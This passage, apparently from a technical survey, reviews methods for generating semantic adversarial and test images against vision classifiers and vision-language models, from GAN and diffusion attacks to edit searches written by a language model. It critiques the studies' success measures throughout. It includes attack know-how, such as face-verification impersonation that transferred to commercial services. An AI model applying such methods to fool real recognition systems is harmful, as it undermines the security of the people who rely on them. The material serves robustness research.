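- They passed each loss through the function s(l), which is 1 + eˡ when l is zero or less and 2 + l otherwise, and multiplied the results. An attack loss of 3 becomes 5, a loss of 0 becomes 2, and a loss of −3 becomes 1.05. Once an image fools the target model, the generator gains little by making the model more confidently wrong.
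- They used this combined loss in only a fraction μ of the training steps, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest. A higher μ gives more failures and less realistic images.

They tested the method on a digit classifier with a proof of robustness to small pixel changes. People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images that fooled it. An ordinary GAN, without the attack, produced far fewer images that fooled the classifier, and people saw the intended digit in only 66% of those. When people had to pick the generated image out of ten, they missed it about half the time, compared with the 90% expected if generated images were indistinguishable from real ones.

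The trained generator makes each image in a single pass, while Song's search takes 100 to 500 iterations. Dunn and colleagues report a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times, which doesn't include the time spent training the generator.

Retraining the classifier did not stop the attack. In each round, Dunn and colleagues added 80,000 generated images to the classifier's training data, then tuned a fresh copy of the GAN against the new classifier. Even after 30 rounds, the generator could still learn to fool the classifier with most of its images. The same kind of defence quickly stopped Song's search. However, Dunn and colleagues counted the classifier as wrong whenever its label differed from the digit the generator was told to draw. As the classifier improves, more of those mismatches may come from badly drawn digits.

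Image quality suffered on larger pictures. Dunn and colleagues tuned BigGAN, a generator for ImageNet classes, against the classifier ResNet-152. Within 40 tuning steps, more than 99% of its images fooled the classifier. In targeted attacks, the classifier typically gave the chosen wrong label to more than 10% of the images within about 100 steps, but the Inception Score usually fell from 70 to 12. This score is high when a standard classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. The human checks covered only digits, so nobody knows how many of the ImageNet pictures still showed the intended object.

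### Editing the attributes of a photograph

An attack can also start from a real photograph and change a few named attributes. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, use face-editing models that take a photograph x and a vector a of attribute strengths, with one number for eyeglasses, say, and another for age. The search adjusts only a. It lowers the margin

max(0, f(x̃)ᵢ − max over t ≠ i of f(x̃)ₜ),

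where x̃ is the edited photograph and i the original label, and stops when the classifier's answer changes. (The published formula has the two scores the other way round, so minimising it would reward correct answers.) The editing model keeps the result realistic, because it has learned to change one attribute and preserve the rest of the face.

The target was a classifier that labelled portraits as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues attacked it on 500 test photographs:

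| Editing model and attributes | Accuracy after the gradient search | Accuracy on the worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network, eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network, age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader Network, nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network, three attributes at once | 1.0–3.0% | 81.0–89.0% |
| AttGAN, five attributes | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN, six attributes | 39.4% | 40.4% |

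The random edits are a rough control for flaws introduced by the editing model. Most of the randomly edited Fader Network images did not fool the classifier, so such flaws explain few of the failures in the first four rows. With AttGAN and five attributes, random edits fooled the classifier much more often than the gradient search did, so the search must have got stuck. A tester who ran only the gradient search would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

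Joshi and colleagues' comparison on faces only weakly supports their conclusion that requiring a meaningful change makes an attack harder. Their best semantic attack reduced accuracy to 1%, almost as low as the 0% reached by the strongest pixel attack they tested. They also gave the pixel attacks a limit of ε = 1.74, the largest pixel change their semantic attack had made. That is more than the whole range of values on a scale from 0 to 1. PGD still left accuracy at 26.2% under this limit, which suggests it was poorly tuned.

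Better support comes from an experiment on artificial data with 100 values per example, in which the attack could move only along k chosen directions. Accuracy fell as k rose. Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound for a linear classifier:

error under attack ≤ exp( −(M − kCε)² / 2σ² ).

M measures how well the classifier separates the two classes, σ is the spread of the data, and C depends on the chosen directions. The bound holds when kCε is at most M. With M = 3, σ = 1 and Cε = 0.5, the bound is 4% for one direction and 61% for four. A pixel attack can use as many directions as there are pixel values, while an attribute attack has only a few. The classifier still labelled some edited faces correctly despite severe artefacts.

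These tests reuse the original photograph's label, which may no longer be correct if a change in age or nose shape alters how people would classify the face.

*SemanticAdv* has a more difficult aim, which is to make a face-verification model accept one person's photograph as a particular other person. Its search mixes the photograph with an edited copy in which one attribute, such as hair colour, is different. The simplest mixture has a single weight for the strength of the attribute. Against one model, this worked for 0.08% of faces, or about 1 in 1,280. The main method gives every value in the generator's feature map its own weight:

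f* = β ⊙ f_original + (1 − β) ⊙ f_edited.

This version succeeded on every face. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights in β keeps the mixture smooth.

Given the gap between 0.08% and 100%, a tester shouldn't report a successful hair-colour attack as a weakness to hair colour. Changing the hair colour alone almost never fools the model. The attack succeeds by mixing thousands of features independently, which can produce patterns that no setting of the hair-colour control would give. Comparing results across attributes is still informative. At a strict matching threshold, edits to skin tone worked more often than edits to local shapes, such as a slightly open mouth or arched eyebrows, which succeeded less than half the time.

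The mixtures also transferred to two commercial services that the attackers had never queried. On Face++, SemanticAdv succeeded in 67.7% of cases, the best pixel attack in 56.1%, and editing the attribute first and then adding pixel noise in 47.5%. On AliYun, the rates were 36.5%, 30.0% and 20.0%, respectively. In a user study under the strictest setting, people chose the SemanticAdv image as reasonable-looking in 39% of trials and the pixel attack's image in 30%; random guessing would give 50%.

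### Changing one StyleGAN channel at a time

StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, has thousands of controls that need no attribute labels. A first network turns the random code z into an intermediate code w. Each layer of the image-making network receives its own style vector, computed from w. The early, coarse layers control pose and shape, and the late, fine layers control texture and light. A single number in a style vector, called a channel, often controls one visible property, such as eyebrow height.

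Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, built a tool called Detect that searches these channels. They cite disentanglement scores of 0.75 for style channels and 0.54 for w, so the channels are better separated but still not perfectly. Detect works as follows:

1. Generate an image from a random code and record the target model's raw score for the class of interest.
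2. Estimate how sensitive that score is to each channel, normally from its gradient.
3. Keep the most sensitive channels, up to 15 in each coarse or middle layer and 5 in each fine layer.
4. Change one of these channels by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the model's confidence, and generate the image again. Leave all the other channels as they were.
5. If the score changes by more than 40%, call the channel influential.
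6. Show a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, the original image, the changed image and a map of the differences. Ask whether the property that matters for the task has changed, and take a majority vote over several examples.
7. If the property has not changed, flag the channel as spurious. If it has, adjust the size of the change until the image lies close to the point where the model's answer switches, then have the vision-language model label it again.

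Suppose an eyeglasses detector gives a face a score of 5. If raising the eyebrows lowers the score to 2.5 while the glasses stay the same, Detect flags the eyebrow channel. The detector may still classify the face as wearing glasses at 2.5, so a spurious feature doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer. Detect finds features the model relies on too heavily, and some of these also lead to errors.

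Realism depends on moderate step sizes and a generator trained on the right kind of image, so the tester needs separate StyleGANs for faces, dogs and cars. Any remaining entanglement between attributes also carries over into the test images. If a channel adds glasses and slightly changes the eyebrows, Chen and colleagues count it as relevant and ignore the eyebrow change, which could hide a spurious effect.

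Chen and colleagues compared two eyeglasses classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. One was a ResNet-50 with all its weights trained on the task (99.70%). The other was SWAG, a vision transformer with a fixed backbone and a newly trained final part (99.17%), which they chose for its reported robustness to spurious features. Among the channels that were influential for more than one image, Detect classified 65% as relevant for the ResNet and 41% for SWAG. The ResNet's spurious channels included eyebrow height, clothing and frame style, while SWAG's included face width, lighting and exposure. The counts of relevant and spurious channels add up to more than the number selected, so some channels apparently fell into both groups, and the percentages are less precise than they look.

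For YOLOv8, a newer detector than the one Shetty and colleagues attacked, Detect flagged changes in colour saturation, contrast and a bronze tint on cars. Because this generator makes only cars, Chen and colleagues treated every channel as irrelevant to the label. But YOLOv8 recognised 97.63% of the vehicles in LSUN Cars when "truck" also counted as correct and only 78.83% when it did not. Detect could therefore flag a channel as spurious for making a car look more like a pickup, even though a drop in confidence in "car" would be justified.

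Gradients make the search much faster. Ranking the channels with a single gradient took 5.5 seconds per image, while a black-box version that changes each of the 9,088 channels in turn took 139.5 seconds. The channels found by the black-box version also lowered the model's score less, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.51 for the gradient version.

The main baseline was Mimicry, which mixes whole w codes from different images to find pictures near the point where the model's answer switches. On car images, a simplified Detect that skips the relevance check was faster than Mimicry (3.2 seconds per image versus 51.0) and kept more of the picture's structure (a similarity to the original of 0.76 versus 0.33). But Mimicry's car images were closer to the switching point, at a distance of 0.26 versus 0.64. Chen and colleagues suggest that a robust detector may require coarse changes, which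 a single channel cannot make. On eyeglasses, the simplified Detect got closer to the switching point than Mimicry (0.06 versus 3.00).

### Truncation, and what it costs

Chen and colleagues also moved their codes part of the way towards the average code before making any changes. This technique, called truncation, replaces a code w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w̄ is the average code and ψ lies between 0 and 1. If one value of w is 2.0 and the average is 0.5, a ψ of 0.6 gives 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. Like the convex hull in the search by Shetty and colleagues, truncation keeps the code near familiar territory, but it pulls every code towards the same point. The images become more realistic and more alike.

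In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured the effect on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). Their main method mixes the code of one class with that of a rival class and uses binary search to find the smallest mixture that changes the classifier's prediction. For each setting, they collected 25 such images, and two people judged whether each still showed its original class. An adaptive version lowers ψ separately for each starting code until the image passes automatic checks. A simpler method, first-flip, lowers ψ without mixing until the classifier's prediction changes.

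| Images | Setting | Accepted by people | Diversity | Accepted failures per 100 starting codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 44% | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 80% | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| MNIST | Adaptive | 60% | 0.252 | 9.3 |
| MNIST | First-flip | 76% | 0.156 | 3.8 |
| Fashion MNIST | No truncation | 92% | 0.240 | 5.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | ψ = 0.6 | 96% | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Fashion MNIST | Adaptive | 88% | 0.214 | 13.0 |
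| Fashion MNIST | First-flip | 100% | 0.227 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 52% | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ψ = 0.6 | 68% | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive | 52% | 0.421 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | First-flip | 64% | 0.386 | 6.0 |

Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between the accepted images. At ψ = 0.6, people accepted more images on all three sets and the search needed fewer starting codes per accepted failure, but the images were less varied. With stronger truncation (ψ = 0.5), acceptance fell to 68% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 search found more failures, at 13.5 per 100 codes.

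Part of the gain may be geometric. If the codes of two classes move towards the same average, the distance between them shrinks by the factor ψ, so the search doesn't have to go as far before the answer changes.

According to the abstract, mixing detects more faults than truncation alone, but first-flip had by far the highest rate on Fashion MNIST. With 25 images per setting, the difference between 80% and 68% is only three images, so these results don't settle which value of ψ is best. A tester can run the same comparison on a new generator, using a larger panel of judges.

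### Guiding a diffusion model towards a failure

A diffusion model's many denoising steps give an attack many chances to intervene. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use an existing diffusion model without retraining it. At each step t, the model predicts the noise in the current image xₜ twice, once with the intended class y as an input and once without it. The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

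ε̃ₜ = (1 + s_c) · ε(xₜ, y) − s_c · ε(xₜ).

This common technique, classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture towards class y. Subtracting the predicted noise gives a slightly cleaner image x̄ₜ₋₁. ScoreAdv then adds adversarial guidance:

x̃ₜ₋₁ = x̄ₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s_a · ∇ log p_f(y_tar | x̄ₜ₋₁).

Here p_f(y_tar | x̄ₜ₋₁) is the probability that the target model gives to the chosen wrong class, s_a sets the strength of the attack, and σₜ² is the variance of the noise at that step. Each step moves the image towards the intended class, then slightly towards an image that the target model would put in the chosen wrong class. Later denoising steps can remove changes that look like noise, which should favour changes that fit the picture.

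The target model was trained on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy, half-finished image may be unreliable. To attack image-recognition models, which measure how similar two pictures are, Huang and Tang first estimate the finished image and compute the gradient on that estimate, but their formula for classifiers uses the noisy image directly.

ScoreAdv makes two further changes to the process. After each complete run, it uses the gradient at the finished image to adjust the starting noise, and then runs the whole process again. The tester can also supply a reference photograph. A saliency map m marks the regions that matter most to the target model's score for the true class, and at each step the method copies those regions from a noisy version of the reference:

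xₜ₋₁ = x̃ₜ₋₁ ⊙ (1 − m) + x_ref,ₜ₋₁ ⊙ m.

If the map covers the object, the attack changes mainly the background. But the map comes from the model under test, so if that model recognises cows by the grass around them, the map may protect the grass and let the attack change the cow.

Huang and Tang generated images against ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then tried them on nine other classifiers:

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on nine other models |
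|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.4% | 23.8% |
| AdvDiffuser | 91.4% | 45.6% |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 45.6% |
| AdvDiff | 92.1% | 49.7% |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% |

AdvDiffuser, DiffAttack and AdvDiff are earlier diffusion attacks. On the model they were designed to fool, these three, ScoreAdv and PGD all succeed most of the time, and PGD does better than three of the four diffusion attacks. The diffusion attacks have a clear advantage only on other models, where they succeed about twice as often as PGD. On those models, ScoreAdv leads AdvDiff by only 1.5 percentage points.

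### When the image becomes the wrong class

Adversarial guidance uses almost the same formula as an older method for generating images of a chosen class, in which a classifier's gradient for "dog" steers the diffusion model until it produces a dog. ScoreAdv uses the target model's gradient for the wrong class in the same way. Huang and Tang describe this step as finding a nearby image that carries the meaning of that class. Weak guidance may produce a cow that the model mislabels as a dog. Strong guidance may produce an animal that is partly a dog, or simply a dog, in which case the model's label is correct.

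The σₜ² factor may add to the risk. In common noise schedules it is largest in the early steps, when the image is mostly noise and its layout is not yet fixed. Changing the image at that stage can change what the object is, while a late change mostly affects texture.

ScoreAdv's definition of success does not rule this out. It requires only that the generator was conditioned on class y and that the target model classifies the image as y_tar. Song's definition also requires that people see the true class. Without that condition, high transfer rates are ambiguous. Images made against the classifier VGG-19 fooled one other model, Mixer-B, in 85.7% of cases, compared with 60.3% for the next best method. The two models may share a weakness, or many of the images may really show the wrong class, which any good classifier would predict.

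GAN searches carry the same risk, and it grows as the target model improves. If a generator draws the wrong class in 1% of its images and the target model misclassifies 0.5% of the correctly drawn ones, generator errors cause about two thirds of the disagreements between the intended label and the model's prediction. If the model's error rate falls to 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%. Song and colleagues argue theoretically that most disagreements should come from classifier errors, but their argument relies on strong assumptions about the generator. When Dunn and colleagues tested an ordinary GAN, people disagreed with the intended label in about a third of the apparent failures. After the researchers trained the GAN to attack, people accepted 90% of the images that fooled an undefended classifier but only 80% of those that fooled the provably robust one.

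The choice of wrong class also affects whether the image is a valid test. Guiding a cow towards "horse" needs only a few plausible changes to its head and legs, but each one makes the true label less certain. Guiding it towards "traffic light" is less likely to produce a convincing traffic light, but may produce a broken picture. A tester can generate the image from the same noise at several guidance strengths and keep the version with the weakest guidance that still causes a failure. If people see a horse in that version, the test has found no error in the model.

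## Finding failures with text-guided editing and no access to gradients

A tester with only black-box access can't use gradients to choose how to change an image. For example, a company that rents a classifier through a web service may receive a score for every class or only the top label, and it usually pays for each image it submits, called a query. A good method finds failures in few queries.

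### Random colour shifts

The simplest search changes an image's colours at random until the answer changes. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, first convert the image from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, saturation is how strong the colour is, and value is brightness. All three run from 0 to 1. With a maximum of N trials, trial i works as follows, starting from i = 0:

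1. Draw a hue shift between 0 and 1 and a saturation shift between −i/N and i/N.
2. Add the same two shifts to every pixel and leave value unchanged. Hue wraps around, so 0.9 + 0.3 becomes 0.2. Saturation stops at 0 and 1.
3. Submit the image, and stop if the model's label differs from its label for the original.

The first trial changes only the hue, and later trials allow larger changes in saturation, so the search tends to find mild changes first. The search needs only the model's predicted label, not its scores.

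Hosseini and Poovendran allowed 1,000 trials per image on CIFAR-10, and the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network of the time, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random hue shift fooled it on just over 14% of images, so most of the fall came from the repeated attempts. A model trained to resist pixel attacks did little better, with accuracy falling from 87.3% to 8.4% in the results table (8.6% in the introduction).

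These results are for old networks and tiny images, but they show that training against small pixel changes does not necessarily protect a model against a change of colour. The method can't isolate the object's colour, because it also recolours the background. Hosseini and Poovendran rely on the finding that people recognise objects mainly by shape, but they do not report testing whether people still recognised the shifted images.

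### Searching over written edits

In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) search over sentences instead of colour shifts. Their method, Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA), uses Gemma 4 E4B, a language model that reads both text and images, to write editing instructions such as "place the cow in a snowy field". The image editor FLUX.2 klein then carries them out. Neither model needs training for the attack.

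ASA ranks the edits by a margin. If p is an instruction, x_p the edited image, y the true class and F_c the target model's score for class c, the margin is

J(p) = max over c ≠ y of F_c(x_p) − F_y(x_p).

Suppose the model scores a photograph of a cow 0.70 for "cow" and 0.20 for "horse", its highest wrong class, so the margin is −0.50. If an edit changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.45, the margin becomes +0.05 and the model is wrong. The margin shows the search's progress before the label changes, but ASA can't calculate it if the target model returns only a label.

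Each round has five steps:

1. The language model looks at the photograph, the true label and the results so far. It writes one edit to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to the object's material or colour.
2. The editor renders all three edits, and the target model scores the results.
3. ASA records the edit with the highest margin as the winner and the other two as losers. In the next round, the language model writes more specific versions of the winner and avoids features that the losers share.
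4. A procedure called the greedy explorer starts from the best edit, adds the others one at a time, and keeps each addition only if it raises the margin.
5. Whenever the target model gets an image wrong, a verifier checks it. If the verifier accepts the image, the attack ends. If not, the verifier's objection goes into the record for the next round.

Suppose snowfall gives a margin of −0.35, a white coat −0.50 and a car park −0.60. The explorer begins with snowfall and adds the white coat. If the margin rises to −0.20, the explorer keeps both. If adding the car park then lowers the margin to −0.28, the explorer leaves it out. The next round can build on snowfall and the white coat.

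This first round takes five queries, three for the separate edits and two for the combinations. Later rounds take up to eight, because the explorer also tries parts of the previous best combination. ASA stops after 100 queries per photograph.

### Success rates and costs

Song, Go and Jung attacked eight ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 photographs. They compared ASA with four earlier black-box methods (AdvFlow, DIFAttack, CGAttack and MCGAttack) under the same query limit. For each model, the table shows the earlier method with the highest success rate. The numbers in brackets are mean queries per successful attack.

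| Target model | Best earlier method | ASA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | MCGAttack, 82.6% (4.2) | 94.1% (9.1) |
| ConvNeXt | MCGAttack, 49.4% (30.0) | 87.2% (13.8) |
| Swin | DIFAttack, 23.9% (45.8) | 89.3% (12.8) |
| DeiT | MCGAttack, 26.6% (35.2) | 88.0% (11.7) |
| Vision Mamba | MCGAttack, 32.1% (29.5) | 90.9% (11.2) |
| MambaVision | MCGAttack, 20.9% (34.7) | 77.9% (14.5) |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | MCGAttack, 44.3% (24.2) | 95.9% (7.8) |
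| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | MCGAttack, 52.8% (22.1) | 97.7% (6.1) |

The query counts leave out failed attacks, which favours methods that fail often. Among successful attacks on ResNet-50, MCGAttack uses fewer than half as many queries as ASA. But if each failure uses all 100 queries, the average over all photographs is about 21 for MCGAttack and 14 for ASA.

Most of the earlier methods make small changes to pixel values, while ASA can replace the whole background. On a scale of perceptual similarity where 1 means identical, ASA's images scored about 0.78 to 0.80 against their originals, and those of the four earlier methods scored 0.93 to 0.98. The table therefore shows that large, meaningful edits fool classifiers more easily than small changes do under a tight query limit, but not that language models search better than the earlier methods would with the same freedom to edit.

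The two adversarially trained models were the easiest to fool, but they are old. In a fairer comparison, images that ASA made to fool Swin fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 62.3% of the time and an ordinary Inception-v3 57.3% of the time. Training against pixel attacks therefore gave no visible protection here.

The editor has to render an image for each query, which adds time or expense. Song, Go and Jung report an average of 26 seconds per photograph on an Nvidia B200 graphics processor, compared with 132 to 1,052 seconds for the earlier methods, which also needed between 11 minutes and 19 hours of preparation. A tester can also pay for a hosted editor. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), which edits images to make training data, reports 4,396 successful edits out of 5,079 attempts with Qwen-Image-3.0, at a total cost of about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15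 yuan per successful edit.

### Reusing a prompt on other images of the class

To test whether an instruction that works on one photograph points to a wider weakness, Song, Go and Jung applied such instructions, unchanged, to 21,500 other photographs from the same 430 classes. Swin misclassified 36.7% of the new images made with instructions found by attacking it. Across all eleven models tested, the rate ranged from 31.6% for MambaVision to 58.0% for the adversarially trained Inception-v3, and averaged 43.4%.

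These figures count every edited image that the model got wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the edit. A classifier with 20% error on ordinary photographs would score about 20% even if the edits had no effect. A stripped-down ASA, with no guidance on what to edit, no feedback and no combinations, averaged 31.1%, about 12 percentage points below the full search. Some of that gap may come from the full search covering more classes, since a class with no successful instruction counts as zero. To measure transfer, a tester should reuse the instructions only on photographs that the target model classifies correctly before the edit.

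### When the edit changes the answer

ASA's verifier is the same Gemma model that writes the edit instructions. It receives the original and edited images side by side, along with the instruction, and checks whether the main object is still the same and the result is plausible. Song, Go and Jung report no human check of these judgements in their main results.

Model judges can overlook what an image lacks. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests whether image generators can depict the consequences of made-up physical laws. In early trials, one of its two judges, Qwen3-VL, gave high scores to some images that still looked ordinary, so the researchers gave it stricter instructions. ASA's repeated attempts give a verifier more chances to make such errors. If it wrongly accepts one bad image in ten, and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of five bad images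 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵).

The editor can also change the object. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, some of which people tell apart by their coats, so changing a dog's colour may make the original label wrong. Even an edit meant for the background can alter the dog. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks edits made with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image by marking the region that should change, then requiring enough change inside it and little outside. A tester could use this check for ASA's background edits. It is less useful for material edits, because they are supposed to change the object. For those, the tester can compare outlines instead.

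A third problem is that the instruction may name another ImageNet class. If it places a cow beside a barn and the classifier predicts "barn", the prediction matches something in the picture. This kind of leak occurred in 0.9% to 6.5% of ASA's instructions. Song, Go and Jung don't count an attack as successful if the model predicts the leaked class, but their rule covers only classes that the instruction names. It would miss the ImageNet classes "seashore" in an instruction that says "a sunny beach" and "alp" in one that says "snowy peaks". A tester can catch more of these cases by asking people whether the predicted class appears anywhere in the edited image.

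### LANCE: editing without a search

Earlier work used text to create test images without searching for the one the target model handles worst. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), a captioning model describes a photograph, and a language model then changes one aspect of the caption: its subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (for example, from a photograph to a painting). A filter removes edits that change the true class, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match the new caption. The target model's answers don't influence the edits, so the same images can test any number of models.

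Prabhu and colleagues used photographs from 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers tend to rely on context. They also tested each model on unedited reconstructions, to control for the effect of synthesis itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Target model | Original | Reconstructed | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
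| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

The edits lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points. Reconstructing the images with the diffusion model hardly affected accuracy, so flaws in its copies don't explain the drops. But when people checked 50 of the edited images, they found the original label still plausible for only 95%. One edit for the class "space bar" replaced the typewriter with a stapler, which has no space bar. Wrong labels could therefore explain much of the measured drop.

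LANCE lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 5.8 points, while ASA fooled the same architecture on 94.1% of photographs. The studies used different photographs, editors and measures of success. LANCE estimates how often a typical edit causes an error, whereas ASA counts a success if any of up to 100 attempts on a photograph causes one.

LANCE can also suggest why a model fails. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits and looked for the groups that changed the model's confidence most. ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled less reliably when they replaced the huskies with another breed, which suggests that it relied partly on the breed to recognise the sled.

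### ImageNet-D: generating many images and keeping the hardest

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, used Stable Diffusion to generate whole images from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". Each prompt paired one of 113 object classes with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials, which gave nearly 62,000 combinations. They kept an image only if four known classifiers all got it wrong. After people checked the remaining images, 4,835 were left.

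Most of the generated images were easy. One version of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, classified about 94% to 96% of the unfiltered images correctly, compared with 74.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The low scores on the final set, ImageNet-D, therefore depend heavily on which images were selected. ResNet-101, for example, scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on ImageNet-D.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of selection by applying the same filter to real ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

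| Target model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs that the four classifiers got wrong | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

The filtered photographs were harder than the generated images for all three models. But generation can supply unusual combinations in large numbers, and each prompt records the requested background or material.

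LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 answer questions in words, so they needed a different test from the classifiers. Each had to choose between the true class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance. CLIP had to choose from the full list of classes, so its 21.9% is far above chance and can't be compared directly with LLaVA's score.

### Images that contradict what a model expects

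A tester can also edit an image so that the correct answer changes, then check whether a vision-language model (VLM) changes its answer to match. These images are not semantic adversarial examples, because the true label changes. They test whether the model's answer depends on the image or on what is usually true.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, had an image generator draw animals and then add a leg to each. Reviewers kept 91 clear images, 23 of three-legged birds and 68 of five-legged mammals. The researchers also altered logos with image generators, and used code to make altered flags, chessboards, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They then asked vision language models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

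Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, they averaged 17.05% accuracy over the seven tasks, and 75.7% of their answers were the ones that would usually be true. They counted the animals' legs correctly only 2.1% of the time. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, but GPT-5 and Grok 4 made similar errors in a later test.

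Removing the background raised average accuracy to 38.1%, so the surroundings apparently made the usual answer more likely. A simple classifier that used only the output of VLM vision encoders, the parts that process the image, counted legs with 95.3% accuracy, so a lack of visual information doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors, at least for the animals. Some of the tasks were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time limits ranged from about 45% to 96%.

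Image generators have some of the same biases. When Vo and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four. If nobody had checked the images, a VLM that correctly counted four rings would have been marked wrong.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) pairs ordinary and altered images in five areas, including object counts, clothing and brain scans. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. The main prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, so some errors may come from following the prompt. Crops and enlarged views of the altered region helped these two models but did little for several open-source models and sometimes made them worse.

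Comparisons between ordinary and altered images also need a control for the effects of image synthesis. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) passes ordinary images through the generator used for the altered ones, with an instruction to reproduce the scene.

### Changing the image and the question together

An edit can also leave the correct answer unchanged, as in an ordinary semantic attack. *GHOST* (2025) adjusts the code that guides a diffusion model so that a VLM's output mentions an object that isn't in the picture. The code must stay close to the original image's code and must not encode the missing object, or the diffusion model might draw that object and make the VLM's answer correct.

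*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) changes both the image and the text, using only the target model's answers. A generator called VQGAN represents the image as a grid of entries from a fixed list of visual patterns, and VLTest replaces one entry wherever it occurs. This edit uses no text instructions. Another program rewrites the question or statement.

If a VLM fails after both the image and text are changed, one change alone may have been enough to cause the failure. To check this, VLTest compares four inputs: the original pair, the pair with only the image changed, the pair with only the text changed, and the pair with both changed. All four use images that have passed through VQGAN, as in a synthesis control. VLTest counts a combined failure only if the model answers the other three inputs correctly.

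A VLM judge first decides whether the original answer still holds for each changed input, without seeing the target model's answer. It then judges the target's answer. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the apparent failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those it confirmed. Counting every changed answer as an error would have included the failures it rejected.

The VLTest trials covered eight vision-language models and three tasks: matching images to captions, judging statements about pairs of images, and answering questions. With the same budget, VLTest's image and text changes found 1.8 to 2.5 times as many confirmed failures as two earlier methods, SINVAD for images and TextFooler for text. On Qwen3-VL, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, every 1,000 tests that changed both image and text yielded 112 to 250 failures that needed both changes.

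Such a failure can occur simply because two small effects add up. For models that reveal output probabilities, Duan and colleagues define a margin η as the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave to the combined input. If the effects add, the combined margin should be

η_predicted = η_image + η_text − η_original.

Suppose the original margin is 3.0, and it falls to 1.2 with the image change alone and to 1.0 with the text change alone. If the effects simply add, the predicted margin with both changes is 1.2 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −0.8, which is enough to explain the failure. If the single changes instead leave margins of 2.5 and 2.0, the predicted margin is +1.5, so a failure means that the two changes interact. Interactions made up 16.5% of the combined failures for which the researchers had probabilities.

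## Checking that the label still holds and the image looks plausible

A search produces images on which the target model disagrees with the label the tester started with. People have to look at these images before the tester can call them failures, and the result depends on what the tester asks them. Researchers often ask only whether an image looks "realistic" or "natural", which can mean any of four things:

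- **Label:** do people still see the intended class?
- **Scene:** could a camera record this in the world? A cow can be black, but it can't be purple unless someone paints it.
- **Generation flaws:** does the image have the smears, blurs or broken shapes that generators leave behind?
- **Alteration:** can people tell that someone changed the image?

An image often passes one of these checks and fails another. A flawless edit that turns a cow into a horse fails only the label check. A photograph with shifted colours can show its object clearly and have no generation flaws but still be obviously altered. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an image valid if a person can confidently give it one of the model's labels. A valid image can still look very unrealistic. It can also show a different class from the one the tester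 intended, so they measure label preservation separately.

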